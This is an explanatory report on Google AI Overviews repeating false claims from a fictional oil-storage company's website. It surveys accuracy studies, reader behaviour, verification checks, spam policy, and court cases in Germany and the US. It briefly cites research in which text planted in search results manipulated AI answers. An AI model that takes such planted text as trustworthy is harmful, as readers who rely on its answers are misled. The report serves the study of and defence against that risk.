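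| **False** | Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals received an award for its rapid expansion | There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame |

The studies cover different parts of this table. Oumi's 91% covers the top row, but only for the main question. The audit's 89% covers the left column, and Xu and colleagues did not try to find out how many of those claims were false. If their sample had included the award answer, with a link to the company's website, their method would have counted the claim as clearly supported, making AI Overviews look more reliable.

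In their health searches, Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an AI Overview was supported and how accurate it was, though on most subjects well-supported answers are presumably true more often. They graded the overviews against physicians' lists of what a good answer should contain and avoid. The correlation between support and accuracy was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship. Overviews without links scored about as well as those with links, earning 40.4% and 39.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, respectively.

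Google's model may draw on its training for much of the medical material and rely very little on the pages. Google might also choose some links after the answer is written. Either would make the links poor evidence of where an answer came from. The Brownsville answers did rely on the company's website. The site probably supported them strongly, but the company was fictional, so that support was no evidence that the answers were true.

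### What a test on obscure companies would need

A useful test would cover a few hundred obscure companies, some real and some fictional, all with plausible websites. Researchers would need to verify the facts about each company independently of its website, such as through phone calls, property records or visits. For each search, they would record whether an AI Overview appeared, which of its claims were true, which claims its links supported and whether the text attributed the claims to the company.

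The real companies matter because a system that never answered would otherwise get a perfect score. The test should also include questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether a company won a certain prize. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) reports that AI overviews in Chinese search engines were right more than 82% of the time when the correct answer was yes, but less than 60% of the time when it was no. Researchers would also have to repeat each search. When Xu and colleagues' software collected AI Overviews for the same search on different days, only 0.24% of the pairs of overviews had identical sets of links.

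The hard part is running this without filling the web with fictional companies. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by altering search results before they reached the AI system. Google could do that inside Google Search, but outsiders can't. They would have to find existing websites of dubious companies or briefly publish harmless websites, as Guerra and colleagues did for their two fictional startups.

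Several published tests partly measure how often AI Overviews are wrong or unsupported. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a Google benchmark that includes little-known subjects, but it tests language models with a search tool rather than AI Overviews. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, included AI Overviews when it compared 28,123 AI answers about itself with the facts. Seer's *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* reports that the systems were mostly right when they gave an answer, which is reassuring for an established company with an honest website.

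*AX is the New AEO* (2026) also relies on the unstated assumption that companies describe themselves honestly. It compares AI answers with known facts about 131 businesses. Answers built from a company's own website were 41% more accurate than other answers about the same business, so Google has good reason to use such websites.

The marketing-software firm Ahrefs invented a company and gave it a website. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that several systems, including Google's AI Mode, relied on a fake investigation on the blogging site Medium over the company's official answers. One system did not make anything up, but it never used the website either. The experiment mainly showed which of two conflicting stories a system would use, whereas the Brownsville website had no competing account.

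The closest match in design is *Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026), a November 2026 test of company research in six African countries that covered 42 real companies and 24 fictitious ones. A simple system that searched the web and gave the top five pages to a language model supplied 78% of the available facts about the real companies and none about the fictitious ones. For five of the fictitious names, a more elaborate research agent reported on other, real companies. The simple system's result on the fictitious names is encouraging, but with only 24 names, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%.

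The fictitious companies that Gibba and colleagues used had no websites. The researchers had made sure that the names matched nothing on the web, so the systems only had to detect a lack of evidence. For the real companies, the researchers counted a fact as available if a public page stated it. By that standard, the Brownsville website would have made the question of the company's line of business answerable, and "global oil storage" would have counted as a supported answer.

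## How readers use AI answers, and which checks help

A false AI Overview does less harm if readers check it before relying on it. Most do not open another page, and a field experiment shows that AI Overviews are part of the reason. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The participants kept an extension installed in desktop Chrome for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 randomly chosen participants, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 used Google as usual, and the rest got AI Mode for every search. Over 95% of people in the first two groups said afterward that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

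### Fewer clicks

On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. The overview cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 72%, an increase of 33%. On searches that triggered no AI Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which suggests that the overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later revised the figures to 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more searches without one.

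Almost the whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Overviews lower down made no difference. But Google chose the positions, so people may have been asking different kinds of questions when the overview appeared lower. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks.

Readers who don't click through to a source sometimes have little reason to, for example when they only want to know a film's running time. Participants were equally satisfied with Google whether or not they saw AI Overviews, but this is weak evidence that the answers were good, since a reader who believes a false answer may be satisfied with it.

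Readers open an overview's sources even less often. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. On pages with an AI Overview, people clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% for pages without one, although the researchers counted leaving the browser for just five seconds as ending a session.

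The 1% figure is approximate because the researchers collected the results pages in April, after the searches, and recorded at most three sources per overview. In Agarwal and Sen's newer data, links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with an overview, it is still only about three clicks per hundred searches.

People check chatbots' sources somewhat more often, at least when they know they are in a study. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users clicked on references about 12% of the time, the highest rate of any system tested. Users were mostly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

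### Trust and persuasion

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked 4,927 US adults to rate answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The text came from real AI Overviews, but the researchers told some participants that AI had written it and others that it had not. On a seven-point scale, the AI label lowered trust by only 0.04 points, a difference that did not hold up in one of the researchers' statistical checks. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points.

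These effects are tiny, so the experiment does not show that links make people gullible. More importantly, trust stayed about the same when the researchers replaced a valid link with a broken or irrelevant one. Participants did not seem to notice bad links even on the first question, where they spent the most time. But they had nothing to lose by trusting a wrong answer, and people who are about to send a company money may be more careful.

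Readers' trust fell by 0.16 points when Li and Aral colored passages according to the model's confidence, and it fell further when the coloring showed only low confidence. A notice that a company's own website is the only source for an answer would probably affect readers too, though nobody tested that wording.

AI summaries can also change opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search pages about four disputed health issues. People who saw an AI summary moved toward its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Summaries that emphasized benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue, but this was not true of summaries that emphasized harms. Almost nobody already knows about an obscure Texas company, so readers might be especially easy to persuade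 about one, although believing that a company exists is quite different from having an opinion on a health issue.

### Google's advice to readers

Google advises users to check important information in more than one place, click the supporting links, look at other results and ask the question in several ways.

Readers cannot always click the links. Agnoli and colleagues collected 3,481 AI Overviews on health questions, and 327 of them cited no sources. Overviews were less likely to cite any when the question was longer, more complex or riskier. On a phone, the links may not appear until the user taps "Show more".

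If a reader follows a link to the fictional company's website to check whether Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals has 850 employees, they will find the same false number there. Following the link is still worthwhile if the reader uses it to find out who is making the claim.

Checking more than one source is better advice, but a directory that copied the company's website doesn't count as a second source. Another page adds evidence only if its author could have found out that the first was wrong. For example, a port authority that collects rent from an oil terminal would know if the terminal didn't exist. Readers can often detect copying by searching for a distinctive sentence in quotation marks, though this won't find a page that AI has reworded.

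Asking the question in several ways has a similar weakness, because answers that agree may all come from the same website. It takes little effort, though, and if the answers contradict each other, the reader knows that at least one is wrong.

### Lateral reading

Professional fact checkers leave an unfamiliar page to see what other sources say about it, a method researchers call lateral reading. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research that recorded fact checkers, history professors and students as they evaluated unfamiliar websites. The professors and students tended to read down the page and consider its prose, web address and "About" section. The fact checkers, who left almost immediately and opened new tabs to find out who was behind the site, reached better conclusions in less time.

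Breakstone and colleagues then used four one-hour lessons to teach the method to 87 students in an online nutrition course. Before the lessons, only three students left a test website to check it, and many others relied on its links, its design or its "About" page. AI website builders now supply all of these in minutes. After the lessons, 67 students consulted other sources, but only 36 of them correctly questioned the website. The other 31 either believed it or rejected it for irrelevant reasons. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

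Controlled studies also support teaching people to check sources. In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) combined 64 such studies and found that training improved people's judgments by 0.42 standard deviations on average, with the largest gains from lateral reading. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a large positive one.

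Short lessons for the general public look less promising. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports small gains, not always distinguishable from zero, in a randomized study of 2,666 adults in Germany. Two weeks later, all groups, including the control group, had improved, and the difference between them was no longer detectable. Fendt and colleagues suggest that repeated practice may help.

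Lateral reading is harder when the subject is a data void. The websites in Breakstone and colleagues' test denied the scientific consensus on climate change, and a search easily turned up reports that fossil fuel companies had funded the sites. A search for a fictional oil-storage company turns up no exposé, so the reader has to notice the lack of coverage and judge how much a real company of that size would have.

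A reader who leaves the company's website and searches for the company's name may get an AI Overview that summarizes the same website in Google's words. The study could not test this because the students took their course in 2020, before Google had AI Overviews. Google's Web filter removes the summary, but the reader has to think of using it. It is safer to go directly to an organization that would know, such as a port authority or whoever gives the award.

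### What each check can establish

The table ranks five checks on a company by how strongly a good result supports the claim that the company really does the business it describes.

| Check | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physical assets | The facilities exist | Whether the company owns or uses them |
| People with independent histories | The named staff are real people | Whether they work for the company |
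| A working phone line | Somebody answers for the company | Who that is, and whether there is a business |
| Age of the domain | How long the web address has existed | Whether it has changed hands, and whether the site is truthful |
| Registration records | The legal entity exists | Whether it does any business |

Physical assets are the first thing to check because they are expensive to fake. A large crude oil tank holds about half a million barrels, so storing 28 million barrels would take more than 50 tanks. Anyone can look for tanks in satellite images, but linking them to a particular company requires property records, permits or confirmation from the port. These checks are much less useful for a business with few physical assets, such as a consultancy.

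Evidence of a person's history is independent if it appears somewhere the company does not control, such as a former employer's press release. A dishonest company can also use a real person's name on its website, so the best check is to contact that person through another organization.

A working phone line proves little, because anyone can buy a number and answer it. The number should come from somewhere other than the company's website, and preferably not from an AI answer either. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* says that people who searched for the nonemergency police line in Salem, Oregon, got the phone number of the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's husband. Mitchell concluded that Google's AI had made up the number for the police line.

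Looking up a domain's age takes about a minute. A new domain is suspicious for a company that claims a long history, but normal for a startup. An old domain is only mildly reassuring, because people buy and sell them.

Registration comes last, even though it is an official record, because it shows only whether the legal entity exists. That can still matter a great deal to a reader about to sign a contract, and the filing lists people the reader can contact.

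The order of the checks changes when a check fails. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of real companies and 60% of fictional ones have a working phone line. If a reader starts with even odds, a working line raises the probability that the company is real from 50% to about 61%, while a dead line lowers it to about 11%. A phone call is therefore much better at exposing a fictional company than at confirming a real one.

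Failed checks can also share a cause. A real company that published an unfinished website might have both dead phone numbers and dead LinkedIn links, so finding both is weaker evidence that a company is fake than it appears. The missing executives in ProPublica's investigation were better evidence, because an unfinished website could not explain them.

### How much checking is worth the time

Few people will do all of this for an ordinary search. Participants in Li and Aral's experiment spent only about 50 seconds on each question, including rating the answer. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. A domain lookup and a search for the executives might take five minutes, but tracing the ownership of an oil terminal could take days.

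Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much the reader could lose. Suppose half an hour of checking costs $15 of someone's time, one company in a hundred is fictional, and the check always exposes a fictional one. The check is then worthwhile if the reader would lose more than $1,500 to a fictional company. Someone who is only curious about an award should skip it, but someone paying a deposit to an unfamiliar supplier should spend the half hour, and a lender or a newspaper should spend much more.

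People seem to make more effort when accuracy matters to them. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* reports that financial incentives helped participants even when the material was technical. Click rates across all searches may therefore understate how carefully people check before an expensive decision. But readers check an answer only if they suspect it might be wrong, and a fluent summary with links gives them little reason to suspect it. The easiest check is to look at who published the source, which takes a few seconds and would have raised doubts about the Brownsville award.

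## Who answers for a false AI Overview

A reader who trusts a false AI Overview bears any loss alone unless someone else is responsible for it. In the Brownsville case, three parties could be responsible: the website's unknown maker; its host, Hostinger; and Google, which repeated the site's claims. Hostinger and Google both replied when Elliott asked about the case.

### What Hostinger and Google did

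A Hostinger spokesperson told ProPublica that the company reviewed the site after the newsroom's inquiry and suspended it because of "the violations identified". The spokesperson did not specify which of Hostinger's terms the customer had broken. Elliott gives no date for the suspension, so the attorney's letter may also have contributed, but the spokesperson credited only the inquiry.

The suspension stopped the site from misleading new visitors and removed the source of Google's answers. The maker could still publish the same text through another hosting company, and the suspension did nothing for anyone who had already relied on the site.

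Google conceded less. Its spokesperson said that AI Overviews provide reliable information "for the vast majority of queries" and that Google uses examples like Elliott's to improve its search systems. The claim about reliability may well be true of ordinary searches, but it offers little assurance to someone asking about one obscure company. Using examples to improve search could mean anything from changing the ranking to adding an entry to a list of known failures. Google did not promise to correct the two answers or alert people who had seen them.

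Nobody has reported whether the false answers disappeared, and Elliott does not mention repeating his searches after Hostinger took the site down. An AI Overview about the company would now most likely draw on his article and should be better as a result. An answer about the award could still be wrong, because Elliott quotes Google's false sentence about it in full. A model that received only that passage could repeat the claim and cite ProPublica for it.

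### Would the site count as spam?

Google had clarified its spam policy on 15 May, three months after the BBC's hot dog test. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that the update added no new rules. Google likewise described it as a clarification of rules it already enforced, according to Ticong's *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026).

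Google did change the wording, though. It previously defined spam as web content "designed to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems in order to rank highly". It now defines spam as techniques "used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently", and gives attempts to manipulate AI responses as an example. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results.

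If nobody meant to manipulate Google, the Brownsville site probably did not break the rules on manipulation, because most of the policy depends on purpose. The rule against scaled content abuse, for instance, covers large numbers of pages generated mainly to influence rankings. A forgotten test site would not break these rules, even if every figure on it was false.

The answer changes if the maker wanted to fool a lender or a customer. In the current definition, "into featuring content prominently" can apply only to search systems, since users do not feature content. Deceiving users therefore seems to count as spam even if the maker never thought about Google. In the old version, "in order to rank highly" could apply to both users and search systems. The policy also bans sites that intentionally trick users into expecting services they cannot get. Google's examples are online tools, such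 as a fake generator of app store credit, but the wording also fits a site for an oil terminal that offers storage customers cannot get.

Google's software can't easily tell why somebody wrote a page. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* reports that Google began enforcing the clarified policy with a spam update in June, and cites the experiment by Zhang and colleagues to show how hard enforcement is when the planted text is a single comment. The Brownsville site poses a different problem because the policy prohibits deception and manipulation, not falsehood. A fictional company's site can therefore comply with the policy, even though an honest company can break it by stuffing a page with keywords.

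### The Munich injunction

On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two related publishing companies. In January, searches that combined the name of their online store, Verlagshaus24, with a German word for "scam" had produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes". One said the business was known for dubious practices. The overviews also described subscription traps and frequent name changes. According to the official German text, LG München I (2026), one advised readers to be extremely careful in any dealings with the company.

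Google's software had mixed up the publishers with other firms. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. Google's autocomplete had also suggested "scam" to people who typed the store's name.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process a complaint sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

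In court, Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. For years, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held search engines responsible for such material only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. Google also pointed to real customer complaints about the publishers and argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

The judges treated the overviews as Google's own statements. The software had written an answer in its own words, with sections on how the supposed scam worked and what victims should do, rather than just listing pages. "Above all", the judges wrote, the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. They were also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have no remedy, because the owners of those pages could not be made to withdraw claims they had never made.

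The Federal Court had protected search engines because the web would be unusable without them and because they cannot investigate every page they list. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI summaries, because people can find information online without them and Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anybody.

The judges also rejected the argument about links. German press law already holds publishers responsible for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it, since many people read only the front page. They added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link. Their reasoning fits the evidence that few readers click through to the sources.

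Google also argued that the disputed text had disappeared. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. The judges still saw a risk that the claims would return, because Google had not given a binding promise to stop.

Each violation of the injunction could cost Google up to €250,000. But the publishers lost their objection to a claim that they worked with a certain debt collection agency, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The court did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, so the publishers had to disprove it and did not.

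### No ruling from a higher court

Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. The parties then settled out of court on undisclosed terms, according to Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google*, so no higher court reviewed the ruling's reasoning.

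In September, a lower court in Aachen ordered Google to stop spreading AI Mode answers that attributed another man's criminal case to a local doctor. The doctor had already sent Google a detailed explanation, but Google had declined to act. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that the court adopted the Munich judges' language. The court issued the order without hearing Google first, and Google can still challenge it.

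A Hamburg court had reached a more limited result in September 2025, after an AI Overview invented harsh customer criticism of a company. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that the judges attributed the overview to Google but did not hold Google liable for every error. Google has to respond once an affected company specifically shows that a statement is false. That seems a sensible compromise, because Google can't know the truth about every small business but can investigate a documented complaint.

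A Berlin court ruled for Google in June. A perfume company had objected to AI Overviews that named its brands beside links to cheaper imitations. According to LG Berlin II (2026), the company argued that Google profited when users reached sellers who also advertised with Google. The judges treated the overviews as a new format for search results rather than as Google's own speech, and found no trademark infringement. Search Engine Journal notes that the Berlin overview accurately repeated what other sites had published, while the Munich and Aachen answers contained connections that no source had made.

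### How Brownsville compares

On that point, the Brownsville case resembles the Berlin case more than the Munich one. The false claims apparently came from the company's website, and Google's software repeated them. If Google had compared its answer with its source, as the Munich judges said it could, the two would have matched.

The worry about leaving victims without a remedy is also weaker here. Somebody published the claims before Google did, so a victim could in principle sue that person, although nobody knows who it is. The judges' point about Google's own words does apply, particularly to the award answer, which presented a company's boast as a list of recent winners. It is uncertain whether this point would be enough without the other two reasons.

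The greater obstacle is that the answers were favorable to the company. The publishers won because the overviews damaged their reputation, whereas Google credited Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals with a prize and rapid expansion. German law protects a business from false statements that harm its standing, but it does not give every reader a right to accurate answers.

Google told The Decoder that it designs AI Overviews to "reflect the information that exists on the web" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). This defense is weak in the Munich case because the accusations did not appear on the web, but much stronger in the Brownsville case, where the overviews closely matched a fictional website.

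### Defamation suits in the United States

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, sued Google in March 2025 after AI Overviews falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The company alleges in its complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), that none of the numerous sources Google cited contained the claim. The company also says that a customer canceled a $150,000 contract because of what Google had shown, even after its chief executive explained that it was untrue.

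Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to the Minnesota court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. The ruling did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone.

A lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, has gone further in one respect, although it does not concern AI Overviews. He sued Google over 22 statements generated by its chatbot Bard, Bard's successor Gemini and a related model called Gemma. The statements included false reports of sexual assault and of a criminal record. On 24 July, Delaware judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

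The refusal doesn't settle whether Starbuck's allegations are true, because at this stage a Delaware judge has to accept them and ask only whether he could possibly win. Starbuck alleges, for example, that Google's AI generated text saying it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust the output of an AI system that he accuses of constant falsehood. Adams replied that the number might be right and left the matter for later.

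As a public figure, Starbuck will have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His best evidence may be two written notices that Google's legal department received before the 22 statements appeared. In an earlier Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI won partly because there was no evidence that anyone there could have known a particular answer would probably be false. Its warnings to users also helped. Adams declined to weigh Google's warnings for now because the court had no record of who had seen them.

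Outside the United States, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender and, he alleges, cost him a concert, according to OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). His case and the American ones all concern damaging accusations, so none of them tests an answer that made a company look better than it was.

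### Does Section 230 protect an AI Overview?

Section 230, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". This is why people defamed by a web page generally cannot sue Google for listing it. The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

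The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that AI companies are exposed to liability. When a company's model writes a new accusation, the company has provided the information itself. Courts have also denied protection to services that materially contribute to what makes a statement unlawful, and a model that composes a false accusation word by word surely does so. Volokh adds that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue, as the Munich judges also feared.

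Volokh's argument is persuasive for Wolf River, if the company's account of the sources is right, but less so for a summary of a false web page. He is writing about models that produce accusations that aren't in the source text.

For such a summary, Google could argue that the information still comes from the website. If the Brownsville site listed 850 employees and the overview repeated the number, the false claim originated on the site. The victim could also sue the website's maker, at least in theory. Congress passed Section 230 because it did not want lawsuits to make online services afraid of carrying other people's words. A search company that had to guarantee every claim it repeated might stop summarizing small businesses.

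The argument against Google rests on the words "in part". Google's software selects a claim, rewrites it and may drop the attribution, which could count as developing the information. The argument is stronger for the award answer than for a headcount because the rewriting changed the award claim more. But if the website already claimed the prize, Google did not create the central falsehood, so Google probably has the better case under the material contribution test.

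Starbuck's case has not settled the question. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, and for the purposes of that motion it accepted that an AI system's output can be defamatory.

Hostinger could face the same problem. A company that merely hosts a customer's text has a strong claim to protection. But if Hostinger's AI builder wrote the pages and came up with the figure of 850 employees, Hostinger may have helped to create the false information. The customer's prompts would be important evidence of whether the figure came from the customer or the builder.

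### Who could have a claim

Elliott does not report that anyone lost money, so any lawsuit over the Brownsville site is hypothetical. The most natural plaintiff would be an investor or customer who paid someone because they believed the company was real. A plaintiff suing the person who deceived them would generally have to show that this person knowingly or recklessly made a false statement to get them to act, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Emails and a bank transfer might make the last two easy to prove, but proving who made the statement would be harder.

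A claim against Google would be much weaker. Google did not know the statement was false, so the investor would probably have to argue negligence and show that Google owed a duty of care to a stranger using a free search engine. Google would cite Section 230 and its own warning that AI Overviews make mistakes. The Munich judges gave little weight to a reader's ability to check an answer. But in that case other people were reading the false answers, so the publishers could not protect themselves by checking, as an investor could have done with a phone call.

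The caterer, the taxi service and the OB-GYN office would struggle for a different reason. The website displayed phone numbers listed for them, but as far as Elliott reports, neither the site nor Google made any statement about them, and a defamation claim requires a false and damaging one. They might have a complaint if the site had sent them many misdirected calls, but the lines were dead when the reporters tried them.

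America First Refining has a somewhat better case because the site used its office address. It could argue that visitors would assume the two companies were connected, but it would have to show that this mistake was likely and had harmed the refiner, for instance because a lender thought it was part of a sham. Its claim would be against the maker of the site. A claim against Google would also need an AI Overview that repeated the address or the connection, and Elliott reports neither.

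Calce and the LLC would struggle to show that praise had damaged their reputation. They could argue that readers who realized the website was fictional would take them for frauds, but the AI Overviews presented the website's claims as true. If Google's software had instead called Calce a con man because of a website he did not make, his position would be much closer to that of the Munich publishers.
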